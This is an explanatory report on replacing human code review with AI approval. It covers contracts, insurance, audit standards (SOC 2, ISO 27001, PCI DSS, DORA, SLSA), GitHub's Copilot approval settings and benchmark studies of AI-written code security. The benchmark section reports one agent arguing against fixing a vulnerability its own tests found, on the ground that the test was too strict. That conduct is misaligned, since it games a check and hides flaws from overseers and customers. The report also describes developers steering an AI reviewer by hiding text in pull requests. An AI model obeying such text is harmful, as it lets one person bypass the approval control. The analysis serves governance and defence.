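The vendors cover some copyright claims. If somebody sues a paying customer, alleging that Anthropic's output infringes their intellectual property, Anthropic will defend the customer and pay any judgment, and the liability cap doesn't apply. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, contain a similar indemnity for API and enterprise customers.

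These indemnities have broad exclusions. Anthropic excludes claims over patented inventions in the output, and claims to the extent that they arise from the customer's edits or from combining the output with other technology. OpenAI's exclusion is broader, covering any output that was "modified, transformed, or used in combination with" products from elsewhere. Taken literally, that excludes most production code, which rarely ships unedited and on its own. A company could lose its indemnity because a human reviewer asked for a correction. OpenAI may not enforce the clause that strictly, but the common claim that vendors cover copyright and not faulty code, if anything, overstates their coverage.

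Randall thinks the difference is about pricing. A vendor can estimate how often copyright claims will arise and limit what it pays, but the cost of a bug depends on the customer's business. A small games studio might lose an afternoon to a mistake that would cost a bank millions.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* discusses StrongDM, which forbids human review of its code. It considers who would be liable if an error no human had seen broke an access system: the engineers who designed the process, the AI provider, or the company that sold the product. Between businesses, this mostly depends on the contracts. The AI provider has disclaimed the loss, so the seller pays its customer's claim up to the cap in its own contract, and the customer bears the rest. The caps do not bind people outside those contracts, such as employees whose salaries leaked,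 and their position is less clear.

Human review may prevent a fault or help the seller show that it took care, but it doesn't change who bears the loss.

### Insurers are excluding AI

In 2026, software companies can be less certain that their insurance will cover the rest. Lucas (2026) reports in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that AI exclusions are spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies, and that most policyholders haven't checked theirs.

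The best-documented exclusion comes from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers and is unrelated to the ISO that publishes security standards. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force. State-licensed insurers offered no product to replace the lost cover. Agent Liability EU, a website on insurance for AI agents, quotes the Insurance Services Office's definition of generative AI as covering systems that create "text, images, audio, video or code".

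ISO's exclusion probably matters less to a software company than you would expect from the numbers, because general liability insurance mainly covers injuries, property damage and some advertising claims. If faulty code costs a customer money, the software company would normally claim on its errors and omissions policy, which covers mistakes in professional work. Some insurers have started restricting these policies too. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes an "absolute" exclusion from the insurer Berkley that applies to the use or development of AI. The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers may also narrow cover quietly by revising definitions in their basic forms, so looking for a clause headed "AI exclusion" isn't enough.

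Cyber insurance, which covers the costs of data breaches, seems less affected by AI exclusions than other types of insurance. Independent Agent's *Artificial Intelligence Exclusions Are Creeping into Insurance* reports that cyber policies still pay claims for now and that the broad exclusions are mostly in other types of policy. Fenwick, however, includes cyber among the types of coverage that insurers are narrowing.

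An absolute exclusion applies because the company used AI, so having a person approve the code would not obviously restore cover. Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, lawyers at Slaughter and May, say some insurers are considering making cover and price depend on how well a company governs its use of AI. Human review would matter more under that approach, because an insurer might ask who approves changes and charge more if no one does.

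### Can a company simply change the promise?

A software company can usually change the security measures it has promised customers. Sketch reserves the right to amend its measures as long as the amendments "do not materially decrease the overall security of the Service". OpenAI can also update its measures, and if an update materially weakens them overall, a customer has five business days to give notice that it is leaving. Terms like these would let a company replace human review with something else, provided that customers remain about as safe overall.

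The payroll company could rewrite its policy, agree the new control with its auditor, update the annex, tell its customers and correct its standard questionnaire answers. It should change the repository setting only after finishing these steps, because every merge made under the new setting before then would break a promise. The work is tedious but takes months at most, so a contract can explain why a company didn't drop human review as soon as its agents were good enough, but is a poor explanation for keeping the rule for years.

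The stronger objections to dropping human review are commercial. Randall imagines telling a customer's security team that "nothing with a pulse" reviewed a change, and thinks the company would probably lose the ensuing argument. Stanford Law School adds that buyers have no accepted way to judge an honest description of AI testing, because no procurement checklist or industry standard covers it. A nervous buyer may prefer a competitor that can still say people review its code, even if those reviewers don't read it.

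The company also has to show that security hasn't materially decreased, which is difficult if it never measured what its human reviewers caught.

Large customers such as banks and hospitals are a further obstacle because they often negotiate their own terms, which the supplier can't amend alone. The payroll company runs one copy of its main code for all its customers, so if one bank insists on human review of every change, the other customers' changes have to wait for a reviewer too. The company might do better to offer the bank a narrower promise based on risk tiering, with a person still approving any change that touches customers' data, logins or payments.

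## Do security standards and laws require the reviewer to be human?

Most security standards and laws do not require the reviewer to be human. The payment card industry's standard explicitly permits automated code review. A voluntary standard for software supply chains requires two people to agree to each change, but only at its highest level. Most of the others require a company to approve its changes and to separate conflicting duties, without defining who or what can give the approval. Their drafters probably assumed it would be a person, and many auditors assume the same. If a company lets AI approve changes, its auditor can therefore object even when the company complies with the text of the standard.

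### SOC 2

SOC 2 auditors test a company's controls, the safeguards it says it operates, against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The criterion on changes, CC8.1, is a single sentence in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). It requires a company to authorise, test, document and approve its changes, among other steps, "to meet its objectives". It doesn't mention code review or specify who approves.

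Under each criterion the AICPA lists "points of focus", features that a good process usually has. For CC8.1 they include authorising a change before anyone develops it and approving it before it takes effect. They aren't mandatory, and the AICPA states that auditors can apply the criteria without assessing whether a company addresses each point. The audit firm Baker Tilly similarly advises in *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* that the company and its auditor should decide whether the controls materially meet the criterion.

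The AICPA revised the points of focus in 2022 but left the criteria unchanged (EY, 2022). *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, from the audit firm Wolf & Company, says one revision ensures that "no one can approve or test their own work", and calls the revisions "new control requirements". This is too strong, because the revised point concerns how a company deploys changes, and gives preventing a single user from both developing and implementing code as an example of separating responsibilities. The AICPA's text still had this wording on 1 November 2026, when it was downloaded for Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*.

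In practice, the points matter more than the AICPA's disclaimer suggests. KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Academy*, a guide from an audit firm, tells companies that auditors will use them to judge compliance with CC8.1. A company that lets people approve their own changes would need a good explanation.

In a SOC 2 audit, the phrase "to meet its objectives" includes meeting the company's commitments to customers, which the AICPA says are usually made in places such as written contracts and public statements. So if the payroll company has promised that a person reviews every change, CC8.1 in effect requires human review. A competitor that promised only "a code review process" has more freedom under the same criterion.

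For a type 1 SOC 2 report, auditors judge only whether the controls are well designed. For a type 2 report, they also test whether the controls worked over a period, and list the tests and results. They pick a sample of merged changes and look for the ticket, the approval and the test results behind each one. They also check who can switch the approval rule off. *A Candid Look at the Shifting Landscape of Change Management for Audit*, from ISACA, an association of IT auditors, calls it a common flaw to let engineers modify branch protection at will. An engineer with that power could disable the rule, merge a change and restore the rule a minute later, and a screenshot of the setting on the day of the audit would show nothing wrong.

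Reading each pull request is only one way to satisfy a SOC 2 auditor. Sensiba's *Independent Code Review (systematically enforced segregation of duties)*, also from an audit firm, describes the goal as having "at least two individuals" involved in every code change, and lists four methods:

- The repository enforces peer review of each change.
- The system requires approval of each release before deployment.
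- Developers have no access to production, and a separate operations team releases their work.
- Automatic alerts tell someone about code changes and deployments. Sensiba regards this as a last resort for small organisations.

Only the first method requires a colleague to look at individual changes. Under the second, a manager could approve a week of agents' work at once without reading any of it. A company that finds review too slow could therefore stop reviewing individual pull requests and keep a human approver to satisfy its auditor, without giving an AI any power to approve. It would still have a second person's agreement, but would lose most of the chance to catch defects or spread knowledge of the code.

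### ISO 27001

ISO 27001 is the international standard for managing information security, and many companies outside the United States prefer it to SOC 2. Four controls in the 2022 edition are relevant to code review, but none mentions a human reviewer. Control 8.32 requires changes to go through change management procedures, 8.25 requires rules for secure development, 8.29 requires security testing during development and before acceptance, and 5.3 requires a company to separate conflicting duties. Auditors sample much the same things as for SOC 2. Randall adds that they look for access settings proving that whoever wrote a change didn't also release it.

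A companion standard, ISO 27002, gives optional guidance on how to meet these controls. It includes code review among the ways to test for security flaws. It also lists initiating, approving and executing a change among the duties that may need separating. That would cover a developer who prompts an agent, since the developer initiates the change even if the agent writes all the code. For small organisations that can't separate every duty, the guidance suggests monitoring and closer supervision.

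ISO 27001 partly addresses who writes the code. Randall notes that it has controls for screening staff and overseeing outsourced development. Neither was designed for AI agents. An employer can't run a background check on a model, for example, so a company would presumably assess the AI vendor as it would any other supplier.

### Payment cards

Requirement 6.2.3 of the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) obliges companies that handle card payments to review custom software for vulnerabilities before release. According to WithPCI, a website that reproduces version 4.0.1 of the standard, companies may carry out these reviews "using either manual or automated processes, or a combination of both", so the requirement doesn't oblige a second person to read the code.

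PCI DSS requirement 6.2.3.1 requires people only "if manual code reviews are performed". In that case, a reviewer who knows about secure coding and did not write the code must review it, and management must approve the change before release, according to WithPCI's page on the requirement. A person formally responsible for releases can count as management if they neither wrote nor reviewed the change, according to The Art of Service's *PCI DSS 4.0 6.2.3.1*. A manual review can therefore take three people. A company that reviews its code only with automated tools avoids these conditions, which gives it an incentive to drop manual review.

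Some of the confusion comes from the previous version of PCI DSS, which required an independent reviewer unconditionally. *Code Reviews*, which the security firm SecurityMetrics updated in November 2026, still cites the old requirement number, 6.3.2, and says that someone other than the author must review the code "manually or automatically".

Even when review is automated, Requirement 6.5.1 calls for authorised parties to approve changes to production and document that approval, and assessors presumably expect those parties to be people. Requirement 6.5.4 separates duties between production and the environments where developers build and test. According to a note in Securitm's copy of the standard, small teams can reach the same goal in other ways, such as having one person use separate accounts for separate roles.

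PCI DSS assessors read the company's procedures, interview staff and examine evidence that the company reviewed its code changes. An AI reviewer can probably count as an automated process under requirement 6.2.3, as long as it checks for the vulnerabilities the standard covers. PCI DSS doesn't require a person to read every change, but change approval must include more than the AI's review.

### Listed companies and European banks

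The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting. It doesn't mention code, but auditors test how a company changes the software behind its accounts, since a dishonest developer could alter the figures there. Their tests would cover a change to how the software calculates tax, but probably not the payslip button. The payroll company can be affected even if it isn't listed, because its listed customers may want a SOC 1 report, which covers a supplier's controls that affect its customers' accounts.

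ISACA's *A Step-by-Step SoD Implementation Guide* describes segregation of duties under the act as a way to stop any employee or group of employees from being able to "perpetrate and to conceal errors or fraud". Read literally, this means an AI approval doesn't help, because it doesn't add a second employee. On a more generous reading, the control works if the developer can't get the AI to approve a fraudulent change. Wolters Kluwer (2024) has a stricter version of the rule, in which an independent individual moves the change into production and nobody authorises their own work. This applies "whether the change is promoted by a human or through automated promotion tools", so automating the merge doesn't remove the need for independent authorisation.

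The European Union's rules for financial companies are more specific. Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 sets out technical details of the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. Article 16 of the regulation requires financial companies to review source code, and to test and approve systems before using them. It describes the code reviews as covering both static testing, which examines code without running it, and dynamic testing, which tests code while it runs. Tools do most of this work, so Article 16 probably doesn't require a human reviewer.

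Article 17 requires companies to keep the functions that approve changes independent of the functions that request and implement them. Under other texts, a bank might argue that a developer could approve a change because an agent had implemented it. Article 17 rules this out because the developer who prompted the agent requested the change. Deutsche Bank's public account of its policy left open whether developers could review their own agents' code, but the bank is subject to this article and presumably can't allow it.

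However, "functions" are not necessarily people, so a bank could argue that an AI reviewer run by its security department is an independent function. That argument would be much weaker if the development team configured the reviewer. Article 17 doesn't bind the payroll company directly, but a bank that buys its software may write similar terms into the contract.

### NIST and SLSA

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the Secure Software Development Framework as voluntary guidance, although some federal agencies have made suppliers attest that they follow it. Practice PW.7 in the 2022 version covers checking human-readable code for vulnerabilities. Organisations can use code review, in which a person looks directly at the code, or code analysis, in which tools examine it, or both. An AI reviewer would count as code analysis under these definitions, so a company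 could follow PW.7 without any human review. In a 2024 companion document on generative AI, NIST chose not to treat AI-written code differently, because it assumes that organisations should evaluate all code before use.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open standard for protecting software against tampering as it is written and built. Its source levels grade how well a project controls its source code. The highest, Level 4, requires two-party review, which means two trusted persons must agree to each change to a protected branch before it is merged. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes.

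Under SLSA's two-party review, a developer who submits an agent's code and a colleague who approves it count as the two people. If the agent submits the code from its own account, two people must review it. SLSA also recognises trusted robots, automated systems that no one person can influence, but these can't count as either person. No other text covered here excludes an AI approver so clearly. A company can still follow SLSA's lower source levels, which don't require two-party review.

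| Text | What it requires | What an auditor or assessor inspects | Must a person approve each change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2, CC8.1 | The company authorises, tests and approves changes | A sample of changes, approval settings, who can alter them | Not stated; auditors usually expect two people to be involved |
| ISO 27001, controls 5.3, 8.25, 8.29 and 8.32 | Change procedures, secure development, security testing, separate duties | Tickets, approvals, test results, access settings | Not stated |
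| PCI DSS 6.2.3 and 6.2.3.1 | Review of custom code, with extra rules for manual review | Procedures, interviews, evidence of reviews | Not to review it; 6.5.1 separately requires approval by authorised parties |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Effective controls over financial reporting | Changes to systems that affect the accounts | Not stated; common definitions assume employees |
| EU 2024/1774, Articles 16 and 17 | Source code testing; approval independent of requesting and implementing | Supervisors can examine procedures and records | Not stated; the requester can't be the approver |
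| NIST, practice PW.7 | Human review, automated analysis or both | Usually nothing, unless a buyer wants evidence | No |
| SLSA, Source Level 4 | Two trusted persons agree to each change | Repository settings and records | Yes, two people |

### Who is the author when an agent writes the code?

The effect of a rule against approving your own work depends on who counts as the author of AI-written code. If the agent counts as the author, the developer who prompted it can approve the code and so change the live system without involving another person.

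ISO 27002 separates initiating a change from approving it, which supports treating the developer, rather than the AI agent, as the author. Article 17 of the EU rules also supports this. SOC 2's example offers less support, because an agent with its own account is arguably a second user.

An audit might miss this problem if the auditor only checks that the author's and approver's accounts differ. If the agent opens the pull request for the payslip button from its own account and the developer who prompted it approves the change, the record shows two different names. The company would have to record who prompted the agent for each change, and the auditor would have to know to check that record.

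Having an AI approve the change can create the same weakness. A developer might edit the AI reviewer's instructions, hide text in the pull request that steers its verdict, or keep resubmitting a rejected change until it passes. In each case, one person has altered the live system alone, despite the recorded approval. SLSA's condition that nobody can single-handedly influence a trusted robot is a sensible minimum for an AI reviewer under any standard. A company could store the reviewer's instructions where developers can't edit them without a colleague's approval, and log every rejection so that an auditor can see how many times a change was rejected before it passed.

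### GitHub's approval rules

GitHub deals with part of this problem in its own coding agent, Copilot cloud agent. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, the requesting developer's approval doesn't count and another reviewer must approve the change. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot coding agent tasks*, a training page stored in December 2025, says this rule is meant to ensure "an independent review before merge". Randall reports that the agent also can't mark its own pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it.

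The rule works because GitHub records who gave Copilot the task. An agent such as Claude Code usually runs under the developer's own login, and GitHub then treats the developer as the author and doesn't let them approve the pull request. But if a company builds its own agent and gives it a bot account, GitHub may have no record of who prompted it, and the developer can approve the bot's work. None of these rules helps if the repository doesn't require approvals.

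In March 2026, GitHub let administrators remove a manual approval step for Copilot's coding agent, as described in GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026). GitHub had been treating Copilot as an outside contributor, so a person had to click a button before automated workflows would run on the agent's changes. GitHub had required this because workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets.

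A bigger change came on 1 September, when Copilot's code review feature, which is separate from the coding agent, became able to give approvals that count towards the number a repository requires (GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026)). This ability is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can enable or block it for the whole enterprise, an organisation or a single repository, and can limit it to certain file paths. The payroll company could let Copilot approve changes to its help pages but not to the code that handles salaries. If the author adds new code after Copilot approves, the approval lapses, as a person's would.

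Days earlier, GitHub (2026) had announced that Copilot could automatically review pull requests from bots, including those from its own coding agent. The September announcement mentions no exception for these pull requests. If Copilot's approval counts on them, a repository that requires one approval could merge a change that Copilot both wrote and approved. The developer who requested the change might be the only person who had seen it, and GitHub would still not count that developer's approval.

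Randall argued in August that coding agents stopped short of merging because vendors had built segregation of duties into their products, and that better models wouldn't change that. GitHub now lets its customers make part of that decision. If an organisation leaves the choice to repository administrators, one of them can turn on AI approval in a settings page without telling the people who deal with the auditor.

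### What auditors have said about AI approval

The AICPA is still revising the SOC 2 criteria. It published a draft in October 2026 and is taking comments until 15 January 2027 (O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*). KPMG, advertising a webcast on the changes, expects the new criteria to cover "emerging technologies such as AI". In November the AICPA also proposed new criteria for how a company describes its system in the report (O'Bannon (2026), in *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). Those could matter as much, because a customer might learn from the description that an AI approves some changes. Companies with audits in early 2027 will probably still face the current criteria.

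COSO, the committee whose framework most listed companies use for Sarbanes-Oxley, may be further along. The engineering blog tianpan.co (2026) reports that COSO's February 2026 guidance on generative AI explicitly covers AI-driven change management. Even if that is right, the guidance may not accept an AI's approval of a change. The blog itself proposes using automated checks to look for rule violations and giving auditors the results as evidence. People would review what the checks flagged instead of the raw code.

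Companies considering AI approval have had little guidance. In *AI-Only Code Reviews and SOC 2 Change Management*, a post on the user forum of Vanta, which sells software for collecting audit evidence, a user called RK asked whether anyone had passed a SOC 2 audit without human approvers for some types of change. RK also asked how to define "approval" in the description of the control, what evidence an auditor would want, and how to stop Vanta's automated test from flagging every such merge as a failure. Compliance software often has the human-approval rule built in, so a company may have to explain hundreds of alerts before it can discuss with its auditor whether AI approval is acceptable. Since then, at least two software companies, Intercom and Mirage, have described audited set-ups with AI approval.

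The best argument for accepting AI approval is that auditors already accept similar automated approvals. Many companies let tools such as Dependabot update their outside software packages. A bot writes the change, a workflow approves it, and it merges once the tests pass. Randall calls this settled practice and argues that accountability has moved to the person who decided, in a configuration file, that this type of change could merge automatically. The payroll company could apply the same reasoning to low-risk changes written by agents. A named manager would approve the policy, and the AI reviewer would apply it.

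The comparison has limits. A package update is a narrow type of change, and thousands of other companies run the same code, so one of them may find the fault first. No other company runs the payslip button, so nobody outside could find its faults that way. In the Dependabot case, tests also decide whether the change merges, while an AI reviewer makes a judgement.

That judgement is awkward for auditors. They often test a conventional automated control only once, because a program that blocks one unapproved merge will block the next. They take larger samples of human controls because people are inconsistent. An AI reviewer is software, but it may give different verdicts on the same code, and its behaviour can change when the vendor updates the model. An auditor can easily confirm that the AI approved each change in a sample, but it is much harder to confirm that it reviewed the changes adequately.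 The same is true when people approve changes without comment, which auditors have accepted for years, so an auditor who rejects AI approval on this ground alone is holding AI to a stricter standard than people.

Companies that go further have even less guidance. Stanford Law School points out that no audit methodology covers software like StrongDM's, which AI agents build and then test against replicas of other companies' services.

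Looking for a lenient SOC 2 auditor has become riskier. The AICPA has been worried about firms that promise quick and easy reports. According to the Journal of Accountancy, AICPA staff planned, starting 1 June, to identify upcoming peer reviews of firms that do SOC 2 work and to contact the reviewers early. An auditor who expects closer inspection has good reason to want thorough evidence for an unusual control.

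Under the current SOC 2 criteria, a company can probably get its auditor to accept AI approval for a limited set of low-risk changes. It would need to describe the control honestly, name a person who is accountable for the policy, show that developers can't influence the AI reviewer, and agree all this with the auditor before the audit period starts. Persuading an auditor to accept AI approval for every change would be much harder, because a firm such as Sensiba, which expects every change to involve two people, would have to abandon that expectation.

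### Aircraft and medical devices

Makers of safety-critical products face stricter rules, mainly DO-178C for aircraft software, IEC 62304 for medical devices and ISO 26262 for cars. Randall, who says he doesn't work under these rules, describes them as requiring a trail from each requirement to the code that implements it and the test that verifies it, with named engineers responsible at each step. An approval on a pull request falls far short of this. He thinks agents could work under such rules if they produced the trail as they went, but that reconstructing it afterwards would be miserable.

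For the most critical aircraft software, DO-178C requires someone other than the developer to carry out much of the verification, but allows a tool to take that person's place if it does an equivalent job. If nobody checks the tool's output, the manufacturer generally has to qualify the tool first by producing evidence that it works reliably for that purpose. Such evidence would be difficult to produce for an AI reviewer whose vendor replaces the underlying model several times a year.

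## How often does AI-written code put customers' data at risk?

Nobody has measured how often AI-written code exposes customers' data in live products. In tests using features where programmers had previously made security mistakes, even the best agents left the same flaw in about half of their working code. Ordinary changes seem much safer. In one large comparison on GitHub, agents' pull requests contained fewer suspicious patterns than people's.

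### Veracode's tests

Veracode, which sells tools that scan code for security flaws, has tested more than 100 AI models. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average security pass rate of 56%, compared with 55% in its first report. According to Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest of the 11 models in the summer round, at 68%, and six others scored between 50% and 53%. Some of OpenAI's earlier reasoning models scored higher, at 70–72%.

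In Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), each model gets 80 small tasks. The model completes a function from a comment that describes what the function should do but doesn't mention security. Each function can be written securely or insecurely, and Veracode's own scanner checks the result for one of four flaws.

The models do well on two of the flaws and badly on the other two. In the summer report they avoided weak encryption 87% of the time and SQL injection, in which text typed by a user runs as a database command, 83% of the time. They avoided cross-site scripting, in which one user's text runs as code in another user's browser, only 15% of the time, and log injection, in which a user's text forges entries in the system's records, only 12% of the time. (A plain average of the four is 49%, so Veracode presumably doesn't weight them equally.) The headline figure is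 not an estimate of how much AI-written code is insecure, because it depends heavily on which flaws Veracode chose to test.

Veracode has a commercial interest in alarming results and recommends its own products in the report, but it says plainly that it tested raw models, not agents. A raw model is given one function and answers once. An agent working on the payroll software can read the rest of the program, reuse the existing login code, run the tests and correct its mistakes. The company can also give it standing security instructions. This should make its code safer, but a real codebase also contains old mistakes that an agent can copy, and rules that nobody has written down.

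### A flaw that passes its tests

None of Veracode's four flaws is the one in the payslip button. Here is the part of the button that answers a download request, in simplified Python:

```python
@app.get("/teams/<int:team_id>/payslips")
@login_required
def download_payslips(team_id):
    payslips = Payslip.query.filter_by(team_id=team_id).all()
    return as_single_file(payslips)
```

The second line blocks anyone who hasn't logged in, which makes the code look protected. But the function fetches the payslips of whichever team's number is in the web address. If the manager of team 41 changes the address to team 42, they can see another team's payslips. If the payroll company keeps all its customers' records in one database, team 42 may work for a different employer.

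The missing check belongs just before the query:

```python
    team = Team.query.get_or_404(team_id)
    if team.manager_id != current_user.id:
        abort(403)
```

These lines look up the team and refuse the request unless the person asking is its manager.

The developer's test passes with or without these lines. To find the flaw, a test would have to log in as the manager of team 41, request team 42's payslips and check that the request is refused. An agent that overlooked the permission check when writing the code may well overlook it when writing the tests.

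Security specialists call this flaw an insecure direct object reference. *ABSENTIA* (2026), which presents a tool for finding such flaws, defines it as occurring when a request supplies the identifier of something another user owns and the application doesn't check that the caller is entitled to it. The flaw is common, and *Suspected Until Inspected* (2026) notes that it leads OWASP's list of security risks for APIs, the interfaces through which programs exchange data. Valid reports of it keep rising on bug-bounty platforms, where companies pay outsiders to find flaws, while reports of injection and cross-site scripting are falling.

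A scanner can recognise SQL injection because it looks much the same in every program, but access rules differ. *Repairing Broken Access Control in Web Applications with LLMs* (2026) points out that what counts as a vulnerability in one application may be legitimate in another. For example, a finance director may be entitled to see every team's payslips, and nothing in the original five lines shows who has that right. AI models that audit code can reason about such rules, but *Suspected Until Inspected* reports that their answers change from run to run and that they sometimes flag already-fixed code.

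### Agents on realistic work

*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on 186 features from open-source Python projects. Programmers had originally written each feature with a vulnerability, which was later fixed. The researchers removed the feature, asked an agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention security, and ran separate tests of whether the new code worked and whether it was secure. The best of 12 set-ups, which used Claude 4 Sonnet, produced code that worked for 57% of the features, but code that both worked and was secure for only 11.8%.

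Those models are now old. Endor Labs, another security vendor, runs a similar test on newer ones, and *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) reported the results in September. Endor Labs tells the agents to follow security best practices but doesn't tell them that there is a vulnerability to avoid.

| Agent and model | Code works | Code works and is secure | Secure share of working code |
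|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 87% | 37% | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 82% | 34% | 42% |
| Opus 5 in Claude Code | 74% | 32% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 68% | 20% | 30% |
| Fable 5.0 in Claude Code | 60% | 20% | 32% |

Of the working code that Opus 5 wrote, 44% was secure. Fable 5.1 completed more of the tasks, but its working code was no more likely to be secure. Haynes writes that the two newest models raised the secure share of working code from roughly 30% to roughly 42% and calls this a step change, but Opus 5 is an earlier model and its share was already higher.

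*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) covers more languages and more types of flaw. The researchers turned each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three coding tasks: writing a function, a whole file and a large part of the program. The six agents produced working code for 74% to 91% of the 450 tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for 25.1%.

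The breakdown by type of flaw matters more for customers' data. The agents did best on memory safety, where 34.3% of attempts both worked and were secure. The figure was 18.3% for access control, which includes flaws like the one in the payslip button. It was 0.7% (one attempt in 144) for information exposure, where a program reveals data it should have withheld. The information exposure group covers only eight vulnerabilities, so the exact rate means little, but five of the six agents never produced code that both worked and was secure for any of them.

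Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to where the information needed for a defence comes from. A careful programmer can see from the code that it needs a bounds check, and adds one without being asked. But neither the code nor the specification gave the rule about who may see which payslips. The researchers also read 120 failed attempts and report that Kimi K3 tended to leave out whatever the specification didn't spell out. When its own tests turned up a security problem, it generated an argument against fixing the problem, on the ground that "the test is too strict".

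Reminding agents about security helps a good deal. Wu and colleagues reran four of the agents with one extra sentence asking for code free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, two others gained about 16 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro barely improved. A company that never mentions security to its agents is therefore taking a risk it could easily reduce. However, information exposure remained among the lowest-scoring categories even with the reminder. The payroll company would probably do better to write down the specific rule, that managers may see only their own team's payslips, than to ask for secure code in general.

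All three tests overstate the danger of an average change, because the researchers picked places where a programmer had already made a security mistake. Most changes to payroll software, such as rewording a help page, offer no chance to make one. The tests also can't show that agents are worse than people, because the original programmers got every one of these features wrong and would score zero.

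### Copying old mistakes

*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the surrounding code affects the security of the code that AI agents write. The study gave five agents, including ones running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 20 pairs of tasks in real C and C++ projects. Both tasks in a pair asked for exactly the same code, but similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version and insecure in the other.

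Every agent did worse when the existing code was insecure. The share of secure results fell by 35.4 percentage points on average, and from 91% to 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The effect was much smaller in a second experiment, in which agents wrote new web applications next to unrelated ones. The share of new applications that were correct and secure fell by 3.4 points when the unrelated applications were insecure, and rose by 4.4 points when they were secure.

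The large effect comes from only 20 pairs, all about memory safety, so its size may not apply to access rules, though its direction probably does. An agent adding the payslip button is likely to copy the check on who is asking if the payroll company's other download pages all have it, but may leave it out too if an old page lacks it. Telling the agents to be careful about existing bugs made them copy fewer bugs but didn't stop the copying.

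When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to look for bugs in their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. This supports adding a separate AI check before the merge, but it doesn't show whether human reviewers would catch the same flaws.

### Is AI-written code worse than people's?

The best comparison in real repositories offers limited reassurance. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by five agents and 4,027 by people, all from popular GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. Kraishan searched the added lines in about 8,900 of them for patterns that often indicate a security flaw, such as a password written into the code, and found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones.

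Rates differed a lot between agents. Claude Code's was 9.5%, about twice the human rate, but its typical pull request was also several times longer than anyone else's. The comparison is also limited because agents aren't assigned work at random, and people may give them the safer tasks. The bigger limitation is that Kraishan's method matches text patterns, so it would find a password in the payslip button's code but not a missing check, which leaves no text to match.

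Other studies of real code are harder to draw conclusions from. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compares code that AI probably wrote with similar human code and reports security differences that vary by programming language. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a scan by Schreiber and Tippe that found a detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 files attributed to AI, but that figure means little without a comparable rate for human code.

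Some claims have less support. Trent (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*, repeats that AI-written code has 2.7 times as many vulnerabilities as human code, and attributes this to "secondary analyses citing Veracode data". Veracode's 80 tasks involve no human-written code, so they can't support that comparison. Trent also cites the security company Apiiro, which found that AI-assisted development reduced simple bugs but created 322% more paths by which a user could gain powers they shouldn't have. If that is roughly right, agents are getting better at avoiding the flaws that scanners find and worse at avoiding the kind in the payslip button. But this is a vendor's figure reported second-hand, and the increase could simply reflect a larger volume of code.

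Volume is a problem even if agents are as careful as people. Airwallex merged over 3,700 agent-written changes in one month. Suppose that at a similar company one change in twenty touched customers' records, and one in twenty of those lacked a necessary check. The agents would produce about nine such flaws a month, before reviews or scans caught any. Both fractions are guesses, and the share of changes touching customers' records would be much lower at a company that gives its agents only chores.

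### Two incidents

Bee Cheng Hiang, a Singapore food company, exposed more than 95,000 customers' email addresses. Chee (2026), in *Bee Cheng Hiang customers’ e-mail addresses exposed*, describes this as Singapore's first reported AI-related data breach. The company sent marketing emails in batches of 1,000 customers, and presumably each recipient could see the other addresses in the batch. Chee reports that this was the company's first use of an AI tool in its operations, and that the data protection regulator found no evidence of further misuse.

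AI-written code directly caused the breach. Chee blames a bad prompt, and Jungco (2026), in *Singapore’s First AI Data Breach Exposes 95,000 Emails*, adds that the company deployed the code without adequate testing. Neither explanation shows whether a second person had read the code. Sending one batch to test addresses would probably have revealed the mistake, so the incident is a better argument for testing than for code review. It is also weak evidence about software companies, which usually have more safeguards than a food company trying its first AI tool.

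The second incident involves software companies directly. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, September 2026) reported that coding agents had put more than 13,000 screenshots from 343 technology firms into public repositories. Some showed customer records and others showed unreleased features. Agents often take screenshots to show that a change to a page works, which could explain why these images existed.

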